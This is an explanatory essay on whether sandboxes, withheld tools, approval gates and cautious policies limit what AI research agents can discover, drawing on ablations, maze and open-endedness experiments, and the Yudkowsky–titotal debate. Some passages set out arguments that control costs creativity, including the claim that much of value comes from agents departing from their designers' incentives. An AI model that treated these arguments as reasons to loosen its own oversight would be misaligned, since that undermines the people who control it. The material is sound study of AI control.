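# Does restricting an agent's action space reduce its capacity for discovery?

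## What an action space is and what counts as restricting it

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Its action space is the set of things it is able and allowed to do at each step. Engineers often reduce this set by confining the agent to a closed computing environment, withholding a tool, fixing the order of its work, or forbidding any step they cannot show to be safe. A restriction here is any rule or barrier that removes actions or makes them conditional on approval or proof of safety.

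If an agent's task is to find something out, restricting its actions may lead it to discover less. There are three competing views about this effect. The first is that an agent that can try less finds less. The second is that a capable reasoner can work most things out from what it already knows, so it needs little freedom to act. The third is that limits help because they leave less to search.

The disagreement has become practical with research agents, which are AI systems that propose ideas, run experiments and interpret the results with little human help. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) let an agent choose the measurements on a real chemistry instrument, but only within human-approved limits. Some developers have tightened their limits. In October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that it had suspended live internet access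 for all its internal evaluations.

### A robot chemist

A robot at the University of Liverpool illustrates the basic terms. *A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Maffettone and colleagues, 2020) describes how it searched for better photocatalysts, materials that use light to produce hydrogen from water. It worked on its own for eight days and ran 688 experiments, each defined by the settings of ten variables. Those settings allow more than 98 million candidate experiments, according to the university's press release *Experiment too big?*. The robot tried about seven in every million and still found mixtures six times as active as the ones it started from.

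The 98 million candidates are the robot's action space. Anything that would have needed an eleventh variable lay outside it, however promising.

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action. Here the policy was a Bayesian search algorithm, which fits a statistical model to the results so far, predicts how well each untried candidate is likely to do and how uncertain that prediction is, and uses both to propose the next experiments. If a mixture from the second day works well, the robot can stay close to it and adjust the proportions. This is exploitation, which means using the best option known so far. The robot can also spend the next experiments on combinations whose predicted results are very uncertain. This is exploration, which means trying options of uncertain value in order to learn. The algorithm has to balance the two, because the robot could otherwise spend too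 many experiments refining a mediocre mixture or test many mixtures without refining any.

Theorists often measure the price of learning as regret, the total reward lost over a learning period compared with always choosing the best option. If $f(a)$ is the reward from action $a$ and $a^*$ is the best action, the regret after $T$ steps is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ f(a^*) - f(a_t) \right].$$

Regret is a good measure when every trial matters in itself, as when a doctor treats patients. It fits discovery less well, because a chemist who wants one excellent catalyst does not much mind making 687 mediocre ones in the process.

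### Four kinds of restriction

A sandbox is a closed computing environment in which an agent can act freely but cannot affect anything outside. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one for Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software. By default, Claude Code could only read files and had to ask the user before making most changes or running most commands. Users got tired of clicking "approve" and risked approving things without looking at them. With the sandbox on, the agent can read and write files in its working directory, while the operating system blocks changes to files elsewhere. Its internet traffic passes through a separate program that enforces a list of permitted sites and asks the user about new ones, so this sandbox is not strictly closed. Within these limits, the agent can run commands while asking for approval far less often. Requiring approval is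 also a restriction, so the sandbox replaced many small restrictions with one boundary and increased the range of things the agent could do unsupervised.

Limiting an agent's tools is different from isolating it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) protocol for sandboxing models under test has one axis for which tools a model has and whether it can run code, another for its isolation from the host computer, and a third for its access to networks. An agent with full internet access can still lack a tool it needs. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) deliberately gave a language model a weak search tool. The model could consult Wikipedia through only three commands, which returned the first five sentences of a named page, returned the next sentence on that page containing a given phrase, and submitted the final answer. Much better search tools existed, but the researchers withheld them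 to force the model to reason about what to look up.

A prescribed procedure fixes the steps an agent follows but leaves its tools available. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which models and tools follow predefined code paths, from agents proper, which direct their own process. In one of its example workflows, the model outlines a document, a check tests the outline against certain criteria, and the model then writes the text. The model can choose what to put in the outline, but it cannot switch to an interview or a spreadsheet halfway through if the task turns out to need one. The constraint can be fairly loose, and Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* stresses that each step can still use the agent's reasoning and tools.

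With a cautious policy, the restriction sits inside the rule for choosing. The agent has the means to take an action and no wall stands in the way, but it acts only when harm is unlikely. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, used such a policy to tune the flight controller of a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors. They wanted the settings $a$ that give the best performance $f(a)$ while meeting every safety condition:

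$$\max_{a} f(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i(a) \ge 0 \text{ for every } i.$$

Nobody knows $f$ or the $g_i$ beforehand. The algorithm starts from a few settings that engineers already know to be safe, tries one, updates its statistical model, and then considers only settings that are safe with high probability according to the model. Each flight can widen that set. The method looks for the best setting it can reach through safe steps from the starting point, so it may never try a better one on the far side of a dangerous region. How much an algorithm loses by being this cautious is a central problem in the field called safe exploration.

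Real systems mix these kinds of restriction. In Liu and colleagues' laboratory, a human approved the objective, the instrument method, the number of measurements and the permitted samples before the agent could begin, and software then checked each request. The checks refused or deferred 12 of the 465 tool calls in the campaign's main record. Most of these were for housekeeping reasons, such as a sample already in the queue or an instrument in use, and only one concerned an agent that lacked permission to run. An agent that knows its limits plans within them, and a log of refusals doesn't record the experiments it never proposed, so the low count doesn't prove that the limits barely hindered the agent.

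### External and internal actions

An external action, such as running an experiment, making a web request or changing a file, acts on something outside the agent's own reasoning. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) divides the action space of agents built on language models into external and internal actions. Its external actions include controlling a robot, navigating a website and talking to a person. Internal actions work only on the agent's memory, by retrieving something from long-term storage, reasoning about what is currently in view, or storing a lesson for later. Yao and colleagues formalize this distinction with an agent that chooses from $A \cup L$, where $A$ is the set of ordinary actions and $L$ is the set of everything expressible in language. An element of $L$ is a thought. It changes nothing in the environment, so the environment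 returns no observation, but it does change the information the agent can use at the next step.

For the robot chemist, running a reaction is external. Inferring from past results that an ingredient is harmful is internal, as are doing a calculation and checking a proof. Running a program in a sealed sandbox is a borderline case. The program may write files, which makes running it external by the definition above, but its output follows from code and data the agent already had, whereas the result of a reaction need not.

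The three views differ mainly on actions like the one with the flask, in particular on how much of what they reveal an agent could have worked out without them, and how many are wasted on poor candidates. The answer varies by field. A ban on all external actions would stop the robot chemist, but an agent searching for mathematical proofs could continue.

### What "capacity for discovery" can mean

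The phrase covers at least three quantities, and a restriction can move them in different directions.

The ceiling is the best result an agent could ever reach with the actions it has. If a restriction shrinks the action space from $A$ to a subset $A'$, then

$$\max_{a \in A'} f(a) \le \max_{a \in A} f(a),$$

so the ceiling can fall or stay where it is, and it cannot rise. A limit that changes the best achievable result is a binding constraint; a limit that does not is slack. The experiment of Liu and colleagues supplies an example of each. Their plate held 28 small reactions for making a dye: six oxidants, each at four strengths, plus four controls. Potassium permanganate at its highest strength gave the most product, and the best result from any other oxidant was about 8% of that. A ban on permanganate would have been binding, and would have cut the ceiling by more than nine-tenths. A ban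 on hydrogen peroxide, which gave about 1% or less, would have been slack. Before the experiment, nobody could have been sure which ban was which.

The discovery rate is the share of attempts that count as discoveries under a stated test, or the number of such discoveries per unit of budget. It depends on how good the average permitted action is and how well the policy chooses among permitted actions, so a restriction can raise the rate. Breadth is the variety of what the agent finds, such as how many different good catalysts it identifies or how completely it learns which ingredients work.

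A restriction can lower the ceiling on discovery while raising the rate, as an invented example shows. Suppose a robot chemist can make 1,000 mixtures, and a discovery is any mixture at least twice as active as the starting one. Twenty mixtures qualify, and the best is six times as active as the starting mixture. A safety officer then bans a solvent that 800 of the mixtures contain. Of the 200 that remain, ten qualify, and the best of those is four times as active. The ban lowers the ceiling from six times the starting activity to four. But if the robot picks mixtures at random, the ban also raises its chance of success on each try from 2% to 5%, and its chance of at least one discovery in 20 tries from about one in three to about two in three.

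Whether the ban helped therefore depends on how many tests the robot can run. After 200 tests, the restricted robot has found all ten of its good mixtures and has nothing left to try. The unrestricted robot has found four on average, and it needs 500 tests to average ten. After that it pulls ahead in number and very likely in quality. The example also relies on the ban happening to remove mostly bad mixtures. If the solvent had been equally common among good and bad mixtures, the success rate would have stayed at 2%, and the ban would have lowered the maximum number of finds without speeding them up.

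Liu and colleagues found a related effect when they reran their agent on stored data. A simulator returned the archived measurement for whichever reaction the agent picked, and the researchers varied how many measurements it could make. The best possible result was the same under every limit, since even a single measurement could have landed on the best reaction. The agent never identified that reaction with one or two measurements, did so in two campaigns out of three with four, and always did with eight or more. With 12 or more it also recovered the full ranking of the six oxidants, so the extra measurements mostly broadened what it found. The agent usually measured the best reaction at about its seventh attempt. But when it could measure all 28 reactions, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best one at the 21st attempt, later than the average of 14.5 for a random order.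 A limit on measurements can therefore change how an agent searches as well as how far it gets, although this was a single run and speed may not matter when an agent has measurements to spare.

### Ablations

The clearest way to measure a restriction's effect is to run the same agent with and without it. This kind of experiment, called an ablation, removes one component and keeps everything else fixed. Yao and colleagues ran one on their Wikipedia agent. They kept the same language model, PaLM-540B, and removed either the actions or the written thoughts from the examples in its instructions. They then scored each version on Fever, a test of judging whether Wikipedia supports a given claim, and on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages.

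| Version | Fever, % correct | HotpotQA, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts and Wikipedia actions | 60.9 | 27.4 |
| Thoughts only | 56.3 | 29.4 |
| Wikipedia actions only | 58.9 | 25.7 |

Removing access to Wikipedia lowered the score by 4.6 points on one test and raised it by 2 on the other, HotpotQA. The model is long out of date, so the sizes of these gaps are only of historical interest. Removing the actions also removed the fixed alternation of thought, action and observation, which is itself a prescribed procedure, and Yao and colleagues attribute some of the full version's errors to that structure. When they examined HotpotQA failures by hand, 47% of those from the full version were reasoning errors, including getting stuck in a loop, compared with 16% for the version that only thought. The 2-point gain may therefore be due as much to the looser format as to the loss of Wikipedia.

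Comparing two different systems gives even weaker evidence. If one group's research agent has internet access and finds more than another group's agent without it, the two probably also differ in their underlying model, instructions, budget and standard for what counts as a finding, and any of these could explain the gap. A single impressive system is less informative still. Burger and colleagues report a sixfold improvement, but we can't tell from it how the limit of ten variables affected the search, because no second robot searched with more variables for comparison.

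Liu and colleagues apply this standard to their own result. Their agent usually beat a random order, but they call random selection a simple reference and not a fair baseline, since other informed methods could also exploit the layout of the plate. They write that a fair comparison would compare the agent with random sampling, a fixed or greedy schedule and a well-tuned Bayesian optimizer, all with the same information, budget and scoring rules. It would also score separately how well each method finds the best sample, finds the best oxidant and strength, and recovers the whole ranking.

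## The case that restricting actions costs discoveries

The simplest argument for this view is that an unrestricted agent can do everything a restricted agent can. It can therefore match any result of the restricted agent by taking the same steps, and it may have better options. This reasoning underlies the inequality for the ceiling, and it holds for every agent, task and way of scoring results. However, it doesn't show how much a particular limit lowers the ceiling, and often a limit doesn't lower it at all.

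### Pricing a limit

Suppose a chemist adds $x$ grams of a reagent to a mixture, and the yield in grams is

$$f(x) = 10x - x^2.$$

The yield rises to a peak of 25 grams at $x = 5$ and then falls, because too much reagent spoils the product. If a safety rule limits the dose to 6 grams, the limit is slack, because the chemist can still use 5. If the rule allows only 4 grams, the limit is binding, and the best yield falls by one gram to 24.

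Economists call the gain from loosening a limit slightly, per unit of loosening, its shadow price. When the limit $c$ is below 5, the best choice is to go right up to it, so the best achievable yield is $V(c) = 10c - c^2$ and the shadow price is the slope of that curve:

$$V'(c) = 10 - 2c.$$

At a limit of 4 grams, the shadow price is 2, meaning that a small extra amount of reagent adds about twice its weight in product. For example, raising the limit from 4 to 4.1 grams raises the best yield from 24 to 24.19 grams. The shadow price falls as the limit rises, so going from 4 to 5 grams adds only 1 gram of product. At a limit of 2 grams, the best yield is 16 grams and the shadow price is 6. From 5 grams upwards, the shadow price is zero.

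All of this assumes that the chemist knows the yield curve. Someone trying to discover something doesn't know it, and can measure only the permitted doses. Under the 4-gram limit, doses of 1, 2, 3 and 4 grams yield 9, 16, 21 and 24 grams. The yield is still rising at the limit, so the chemist can see that the limit binds. The 6-gram limit is more misleading. The yield peaks at 25 grams with a dose of 5 and falls to 24 with a dose of 6, so the chemist concludes that the limit doesn't bind. But suppose that a different reaction takes over at high doses and the yield rises again, reaching 40 grams at a dose of 12. The limit then reduces the highest possible yield by 15 grams, even though its shadow price is zero because loosening it slightly would gain nothing.

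A shadow price therefore describes only the immediate neighbourhood of a limit. If the curve has a single peak, that is enough to tell whether the limit is slack, but nobody can be sure that an unexplored domain has only one peak. So a discoverer can't tell in advance which limits are harmless, and each new limit carries some risk of lowering the best result the discoverer can reach. The size of that risk depends on the domain and can't be derived from the mathematics alone.

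### Control against creativity

Researchers who study open-ended search have tried to explain why the risk might be large. Their algorithms are meant to keep producing new and varied things without a fixed target, as biological evolution has. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argue in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* that such a search has a fundamental tension between creativity and control.

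Part of the argument is that people are bad at judging the potential of new ideas. For many years, AI researchers did not know whether deep neural networks would amount to much, so the field let several schools pursue different approaches at once. Deep neural networks turned out to be very valuable, but a central planner with the power to stop research that seemed unpromising could easily have stopped work on them.

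Ecoffet and colleagues also stress that a designer has only indirect influence over what an open-ended search produces. In ordinary machine learning, someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy, whereas the designer of an open-ended search sets up incentives and an environment and hopes that the desired result emerges among many others. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, which have no obvious connection with intelligence, yet it produced human intelligence. Ecoffet and colleagues liken the designer to the regulator of an economy or the head of a funding body. A rule imposed at that level can have unintended effects. For example, people released cane toads in Australia to control a pest, but the toads caused ecological havoc without reducing the problem.

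Ecoffet and colleagues' most unusual reason concerns agents that depart from the incentives that produced them. Humans use contraception, make art and care about justice, and much of this does nothing to maximize reproduction. Ecoffet and colleagues think nearly everything of moral worth in human life came from this departure. Much AI safety research aims to prevent such a gap between an agent's goals and its designer's incentives. If they are right, a designer who fully succeeded would also prevent any good that might have come from the gap. This argument is more about values than discovery, although science is one of the things humans took up as they departed from those incentives.

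One thought experiment compares two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and restricts what they tell each other. The second seems likely to make much slower progress, but the first may also discover new weapons and publish the instructions. This is weak evidence, because the result comes from the reader's intuition. The controlled society also restricts both research topics and communication, so even a reader who shares the intuition can't tell which restriction slows progress.

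Ecoffet and colleagues say that the existing evidence doesn't settle whether the tension can be resolved. They contrast the toads with foxes, which breeders tamed in only 30 generations, showing that the products of an open-ended process can respond very well to later shaping. They also propose a test that would directly measure how much control limits discovery. An algorithm would have to find as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. In his review of the paper in the Alignment Newsletter's *Newsletter #115*, Rohin Shah expected safety work for open-ended search to look much like the work for agents trained by ordinary trial and error, differing only in difficulty. On that view, ordinary research agents should show a milder form of the same tension.

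### Stepping stones

Better evidence supports a narrower claim, that judging early steps by how promising they look can prevent a discovery. Lehman and Stanley (2011) tested this in *Abandoning Objectives* with simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network controlled each robot, using six sensors for the distance to obstacles and four for the direction of the goal. An evolutionary algorithm trained the networks by repeatedly keeping the highest-scoring ones and varying them.

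The researchers compared three ways of scoring. One rewarded a robot for finishing close to the goal. Another, called novelty search, ignored the goal and rewarded a robot for finishing somewhere that earlier robots had not. If $x$ is a robot's final position and $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ are the $k$ nearest final positions among current robots and an archive of past ones, its novelty is the average distance to them:

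$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i).$$

The third method, a control, assigned scores at random. Each method had 40 runs on each of two mazes, with up to 250,000 robots per run.

| Robots scored by | Medium maze, runs solved | Hard maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Random numbers | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

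On the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 robots on average and the goal-directed search about 56,000. On the hard maze, rewarding progress towards the goal was no better than assigning random scores, because some dead ends come close to the goal while the real route first leads well away from it. A robot that starts along the real route scores worse than one stuck in such a dead end, so the goal-directed search discards it. Novelty search keeps it as a starting point for further variation because it has reached somewhere new.

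Lehman and Stanley call such intermediate results stepping stones. Their everyday example is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get out, you first have to push them further in. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) argues that stepping stones often don't improve the score on the objective and may even lower it.

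The search's success also depends on how well the filter distinguishes positions. In a variant of the experiment, the researchers rewarded robots for reaching a new distance from the goal instead of a new position, and the search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Two robots in different parts of the maze can be equally far from the goal, so this rule did not count some useful positions as new.

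The experiment varied only the scoring rule, which determines what the search keeps. All the robots had the same motors and sensors in the same maze, so the results are not direct evidence about sandboxes or withheld tools. However, requiring an agent to get permission for each experiment can restrict both what it may do and which ideas it pursues. If reviewers judge proposals by how promising they look, they apply much the same filter as the goal-directed search. The maze results give less reason to worry if reviewers consider only safety, since an unpromising first step can still be safe.

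*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) comes closer to testing a restriction on actions. It describes a coding agent that modifies its own code, within a system that archives earlier versions to build on. In an ablation, the researchers removed the archive, which took away the option of returning to an earlier version, so each modification had to start from the most recent one. The agent then made very little progress on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software faults. Here, too, the latest agent did not reliably indicate where the next improvement would come from.

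*Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a successor system whose agents share experience. It scored 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of that test, while the earlier design scored 56.7% after producing the same number of agents. The gap widened in the middle and late stages, and the researchers suggest that by then the archive held enough different lines of development to combine. The two systems differ in more than what their agents share, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the ablation.

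### Choosing what to learn from

The nested-sets argument concerns the most an agent could discover. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, gives a reason to think that freedom to act also affects how fast an agent makes discoveries. The essay responds to a proposal to make AI safe by building only "tool AIs", which answer questions and leave every action to people. Gwern argues that agents will be better than tools at thinking as well as at acting, because an agent can choose what to learn from.

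Suppose a chemist is looking for the temperature at which a catalyst breaks down, and knows only that it lies between 0 and 1,000 degrees. Each test heats a sample to one temperature and shows whether the catalyst breaks down there. If the chemist can choose the temperatures, she can start at 500 and then keep testing the middle of whichever half contains the answer. Ten tests narrow it to less than one degree. If the temperatures are drawn at random, she needs about 2,000 tests on average to do as well, because most of them land far from the breakdown point and add no information. For simple problems of this kind, choosing the examples reduces the number needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ from the order of $1/\varepsilon$ to the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Gwern takes this result from the literature on active learning, in which a learning algorithm selects the examples it gets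 answers for.

The advantage may be larger when success requires a long sequence of correct steps. A collection of random robot-arm movements will probably contain no successful grip, so a program that only studies the collection has no success to learn from. An agent can try its best guess, see how it fails and adjust. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in records of human games. It then played against itself, met positions that were not in those records, and went from professional to superhuman strength. Gwern adds that records of expert behaviour have systematic gaps, because experts avoid the worst mistakes. A system that learns only from these records may not learn what to do after such a mistake.

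Approval requirements slow an agent down whatever actions it is allowed to take. Gwern applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing: if a fraction $s$ of the total time goes to a step that doesn't get faster, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most $1/s$ times as fast. When human decisions take half the time, even an infinitely fast agent can only double the pace. If a research agent has to wait for a person to approve every experiment, the delay matters more as the agent gets faster.

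Gwern also gives a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose not to act, in which case it is a tool, so tools are a subset of agents. This is the nested-sets argument again, and Gwern notes that it assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless and enough time ahead of it for exploration to pay off. The proof also leaves open the possibility that agents and tools are equally good. Gwern's firmest claim is about long-run performance. Elsewhere in the essay, Gwern concedes that giving a system more choices can increase the total data it needs, because it has to learn how to make those choices, and that training can require much more computation.

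Another difficulty is that the essay counts many things as actions, including which part of an image a network concentrates on, how long it works on a problem and which examples it trains on. A sandbox can leave all of these unrestricted. In the catalyst example, the choice of temperature saves 1,990 tests, and a tool could choose the temperature while a human technician ran the oven. The argument is therefore strongest against restrictions that stop an agent from choosing its questions, such as a fixed list of experiments. It is much weaker against a rule that someone else must carry out the experiments, although that rule does cause delay.

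### When walls help the search

The nested-sets argument shows only that the better options exist. An agent with a limited budget still has to find them, and as the example of the banned solvent showed, a smaller set can be quicker to search. In one of their own experiments, Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that robots could wander off into empty space. The goal stayed in place and every old route to it remained open. Novelty search solved the closed maze in 39 of 40 runs, but solved the open one in only 5 of 100.

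Outside the maze, a robot can reach a new place by walking off in a slightly different direction. Novelty search rewarded these departures, although they didn't help the networks learn to get around walls. In the closed maze, a robot soon had to learn to navigate to reach anywhere new. This is the only maze experiment described here that changed where the robots could go, and novelty search did far worse when they had more freedom. Goal-directed search also did poorly in the open maze, solving it in 2 of 100 runs.

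Lehman and Stanley had already proposed a remedy in *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction*. They added a minimal criterion that every individual must meet to be eligible for reproduction. In the maze, the criterion can be staying inside. The algorithm still selects for novelty among the robots that pass. The idea comes from nature, where every successful organism must survive and reproduce but can do so in many ways.

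Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, varied the strictness of such a requirement in a simulated world called Chromaria. Its creatures are small coloured images that move around and try to plant themselves on ground whose colours resemble their own. Any creature that succeeds can reproduce and becomes part of the ground, which gives later creatures new places to match. The researchers ran the world 50 times, for 350,000 reproductions each: 20 runs with a moderate matching threshold of 87.5%, ten with a strict one of 95%, ten with a lenient one of 75%, and ten in which every creature reproduced whatever it did.

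The world stagnated under a very strict criterion and also with no criterion at all. Between these extremes, the population branched into new forms in an orderly way. Soros and colleagues describe this middle range as lying between a rule so tight that everything converges and one so loose that the world becomes chaotic. *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (2017) evolved mazes together with the agents that solve them, using minimal criteria for both. A single run produced a wide range of working mazes and solutions without measuring novelty.

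These are toy worlds, and the results in Chromaria don't show how strict a laboratory should be. But they are evidence against the claim that more control always means less creativity. They also help explain why the goal-directed search failed in the closed maze while a minimal criterion can help in an open one. Scoring by closeness to the goal ranks every candidate and discards the low scorers, including the stepping stones. A minimal criterion sets a threshold and doesn't rank the candidates that meet it, so a step that looks useless survives if it passes. Many safety rules have this form. They may still block a discovery if every route to it requires something they forbid. A threshold can also be too strict even when many candidates pass, because those candidates may all end up much alike. In Chromaria, a very strict criterion made the population converge instead of branching out.

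### What advocates of constraint concede

Some of the strongest supporters of open-ended AI also want it constrained. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) argues that AI can't become generally superhuman without open-ended invention. It also calls for safety work to proceed alongside the development of open-ended systems, and treats solutions to the safety problems as minimum specifications for any system worth building.

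Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, go further. Their position paper, which they revised for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that the source of such a system's creativity is also the source of its danger. They adopt a definition under which an open-ended system must keep producing things that are novel and learnable to an observer. Let $A_t$ be what the system produces at time $t$, $M_t$ what the observer has learned by then, and $L$ the error in the observer's prediction. Novelty means that for all $t < t'$ there is some later time $t^* > t'$ such that

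$$\mathbb{E}[L(M_t, A_{t'})] < \mathbb{E}[L(M_t, A_{t^*})].$$

No matter how far ahead an observer looks today, something later will be harder to predict, so a safety check today can't cover everything the system will eventually do.

Sheth and colleagues conclude that speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma, in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. If they are right, a safer system must be slower or less original. They also accept that a search without fixed objectives or constraints can reach creative solutions that nobody could get by specifying the outcome. They don't want open-ended development to be "broadly constrained" while safety is not fully understood. They would allow more freedom in art and games, and less in drug discovery, medicine and robotics, where a failure could be severe or irreversible.

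Sheth and colleagues, however, assert the trilemma without measuring it. Their main illustration is OpenClaw, an ecosystem of AI agents that reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days, while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in its registry of agent skills. This shows that growth outpaced security, but it doesn't show that security reduces originality. The word "necessarily" is also hard to reconcile with Chromaria, where adding a requirement produced more novelty than having none. That requirement had nothing to do with safety, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other, but a constraint need not always reduce novelty. Sheth and colleagues themselves suggest building safety constraints into minimal criterion coevolution. They also point out that searching freely can take many attempts. FunSearch, a program that looks for new algorithms, needed about a million iterations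 to find a useful method for packing items into bins.

Their proposed constraints would limit discovery to different degrees. One would keep exploration close to behaviour already known to be safe. If the permitted region never grew, the system would probably find fewer and fewer surprises, and it could not make discoveries far from current practice. Another would limit how much more complex each product can be than the last, so that human reviewers can keep up. This would slow the system down but needn't rule out any discovery that can be reached in small steps. They also suggest confining an agent to a sandbox and limiting its interventions in the real world while oversight methods improve. The agent could still reason, calculate and simulate, and would lose only the discoveries that depend on contact with the outside world.

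## The case that a capable reasoner needs little freedom to act

Some people who write about advanced AI believe that an agent limited to thinking and calculating could still discover a great deal. In their view, people have already collected the evidence for many new discoveries but have not yet drawn the necessary inferences. An agent with a good library and enough time to think could make those discoveries without running any experiments.

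An agent with little freedom to act can make a discovery only if the existing evidence favours the right answer over its rivals and the agent can come up with that answer. Most of the dispute is about the evidence, although some critics also doubt that today's AI systems can come up with the answers.

### Three frames of a falling apple

The most extreme version of the view comes from *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI. The story is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one star per second, and each change turns out to be one bit of a message. The flickering stops after about six weeks and 4.2 million bits.

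The bits form a grid, like a picture, and after studying it for the next ten years, scientists have two main theories. In one, the grid is a projection of objects in five-dimensional space. In the other, it encodes a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that change according to fixed rules. Then a second grid arrives, and its first 128 bits fit small movements of the five-dimensional objects and look nothing like what the automaton theories predict. The third grid forces the scientists to make a major revision to their laws of motion, but the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect. They have worked out much of the physics of another universe from a few still images, without touching anything in it.

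Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his evidence efficiently. He argues that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, although it might still rank Newton's theory higher. It might guess general relativity from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass.

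The argument depends on how much one bit of data can reveal. A reasoner can't expect a new bit to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, so $n$ bits can at best single out one of $2^n$ equally likely hypotheses. Twenty bits are enough for about a million hypotheses, and one uncompressed 640 by 480 webcam image holds about 7.4 million bits. Yudkowsky adds that repeated information doesn't count twice, and that a bit reveals nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with. The ideal is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical procedure that considers every hypothesis a computer could run, gives simpler ones more weight and updates them all on each observation. No real agent can carry it out because it requires infinite computing power, but it shows how far human scientists are from the limit.

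A small part of the claim is easy to check. If an object is at positions $x_0$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ in three frames, each a time $\Delta t$ apart, its acceleration is

$$a = \frac{x_2 - 2x_1 + x_0}{(\Delta t)^2}.$$

An apple filmed every tenth of a second from the moment it drops has fallen 0, 4.9 and 19.6 centimetres in the first three frames. These positions give an acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared, the usual value for falling objects on Earth. Two frames would show only the apple's average speed between them. A fourth frame, with the apple at 44.1 centimetres, would suggest that the acceleration is constant.

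### What the video leaves out

In 2023, a computational physicist writing as titotal published a reply. Titotal accepts that an AI could learn a lot from a few frames, including that objects exist, that they move in three dimensions and that the apple accelerates steadily. After that, each new frame mostly repeats the earlier ones. Even the best camera records almost nothing with its lens cap on, so a more detailed picture doesn't necessarily help either.

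The video can't show why the apple falls. According to Newton, all masses attract each other, but two apples side by side fall straight down and don't visibly move towards each other. Apples of 0.1 kilograms each, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton, which would move each of them about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. titotal gives a distance about ten times smaller, apparently because of an arithmetic error, but a webcam could detect neither. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. Measuring such a weak attraction takes a deliberate experiment. When Henry Cavendish measured it between two balls in the eighteenth century, he needed a ball of about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

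An AI that had seen only the video could also explain the fall more simply. The camera could be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground could pull on everything with a constant force. To explain the fall by the attraction of masses, the AI would have to suppose that an object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple lies out of view. General relativity would be even harder to infer, because its predictions differ only slightly from Newton's in most situations. Astronomers found one difference in the orbit of Mercury, of about a hundredth of a degree per century. They found another in starlight passing close to the sun, which bends by about a two-thousandth of a degree.

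Bayes' rule makes the difficulty precise. If $D$ is the video, the relative probability of the two theories after seeing it is

$$\frac{P(\text{Einstein} \mid D)}{P(\text{Newton} \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid \text{Einstein})}{P(D \mid \text{Newton})} \times \frac{P(\text{Einstein})}{P(\text{Newton})}.$$

Both theories predict practically the same pixels, so the first fraction on the right is about 1 however intelligent the reasoner is, and the video barely changes the odds.

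titotal also plays a trick on the reader. The reply opens with a picture of an apple and one of some grass, and invites readers to work out how a superintelligence could deduce general relativity from them. Near the end, it reveals that both pictures are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

The two writers are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky says only that general relativity would be among the hypotheses under consideration. This assumes that the laws of physics are simple enough, and the reasoner fast enough, for the theory to turn up early in a search through possible laws. titotal reads the passage as saying that the AI would think the theory fairly likely, and assumes that a theory hasn't been deduced until the evidence favours it over its rivals. Both assumptions could be true. The stricter standard is more useful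 for discovery, because an agent with general relativity on a list of a billion candidates can do little with it except work out which measurement would help.

titotal wins the argument about the apple, but real agents would have far more to work with. In a companion essay, *Einstein’s Speed*, Yudkowsky defends a more modest position by making fun of imaginary physicists who insist that nobody could have reached general relativity from the orbit of Mercury without many further experiments. Einstein did complete the theory in 1915, four years before astronomers measured the bending of starlight. He relied on evidence that other physicists also had. titotal accepts that an AI with the same information as human scientists could reach the laws of physics much faster than they did, but not without the results of their experiments.

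### A scientist that doesn't act

Some AI researchers want to build a capable reasoner with little freedom to act because they think it would be safer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals in the world. The paper describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and affordances, meaning the range of actions a system can take. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can't move, may be very intelligent but has no affordances. Scientist AI would have intelligence without goals or affordances.

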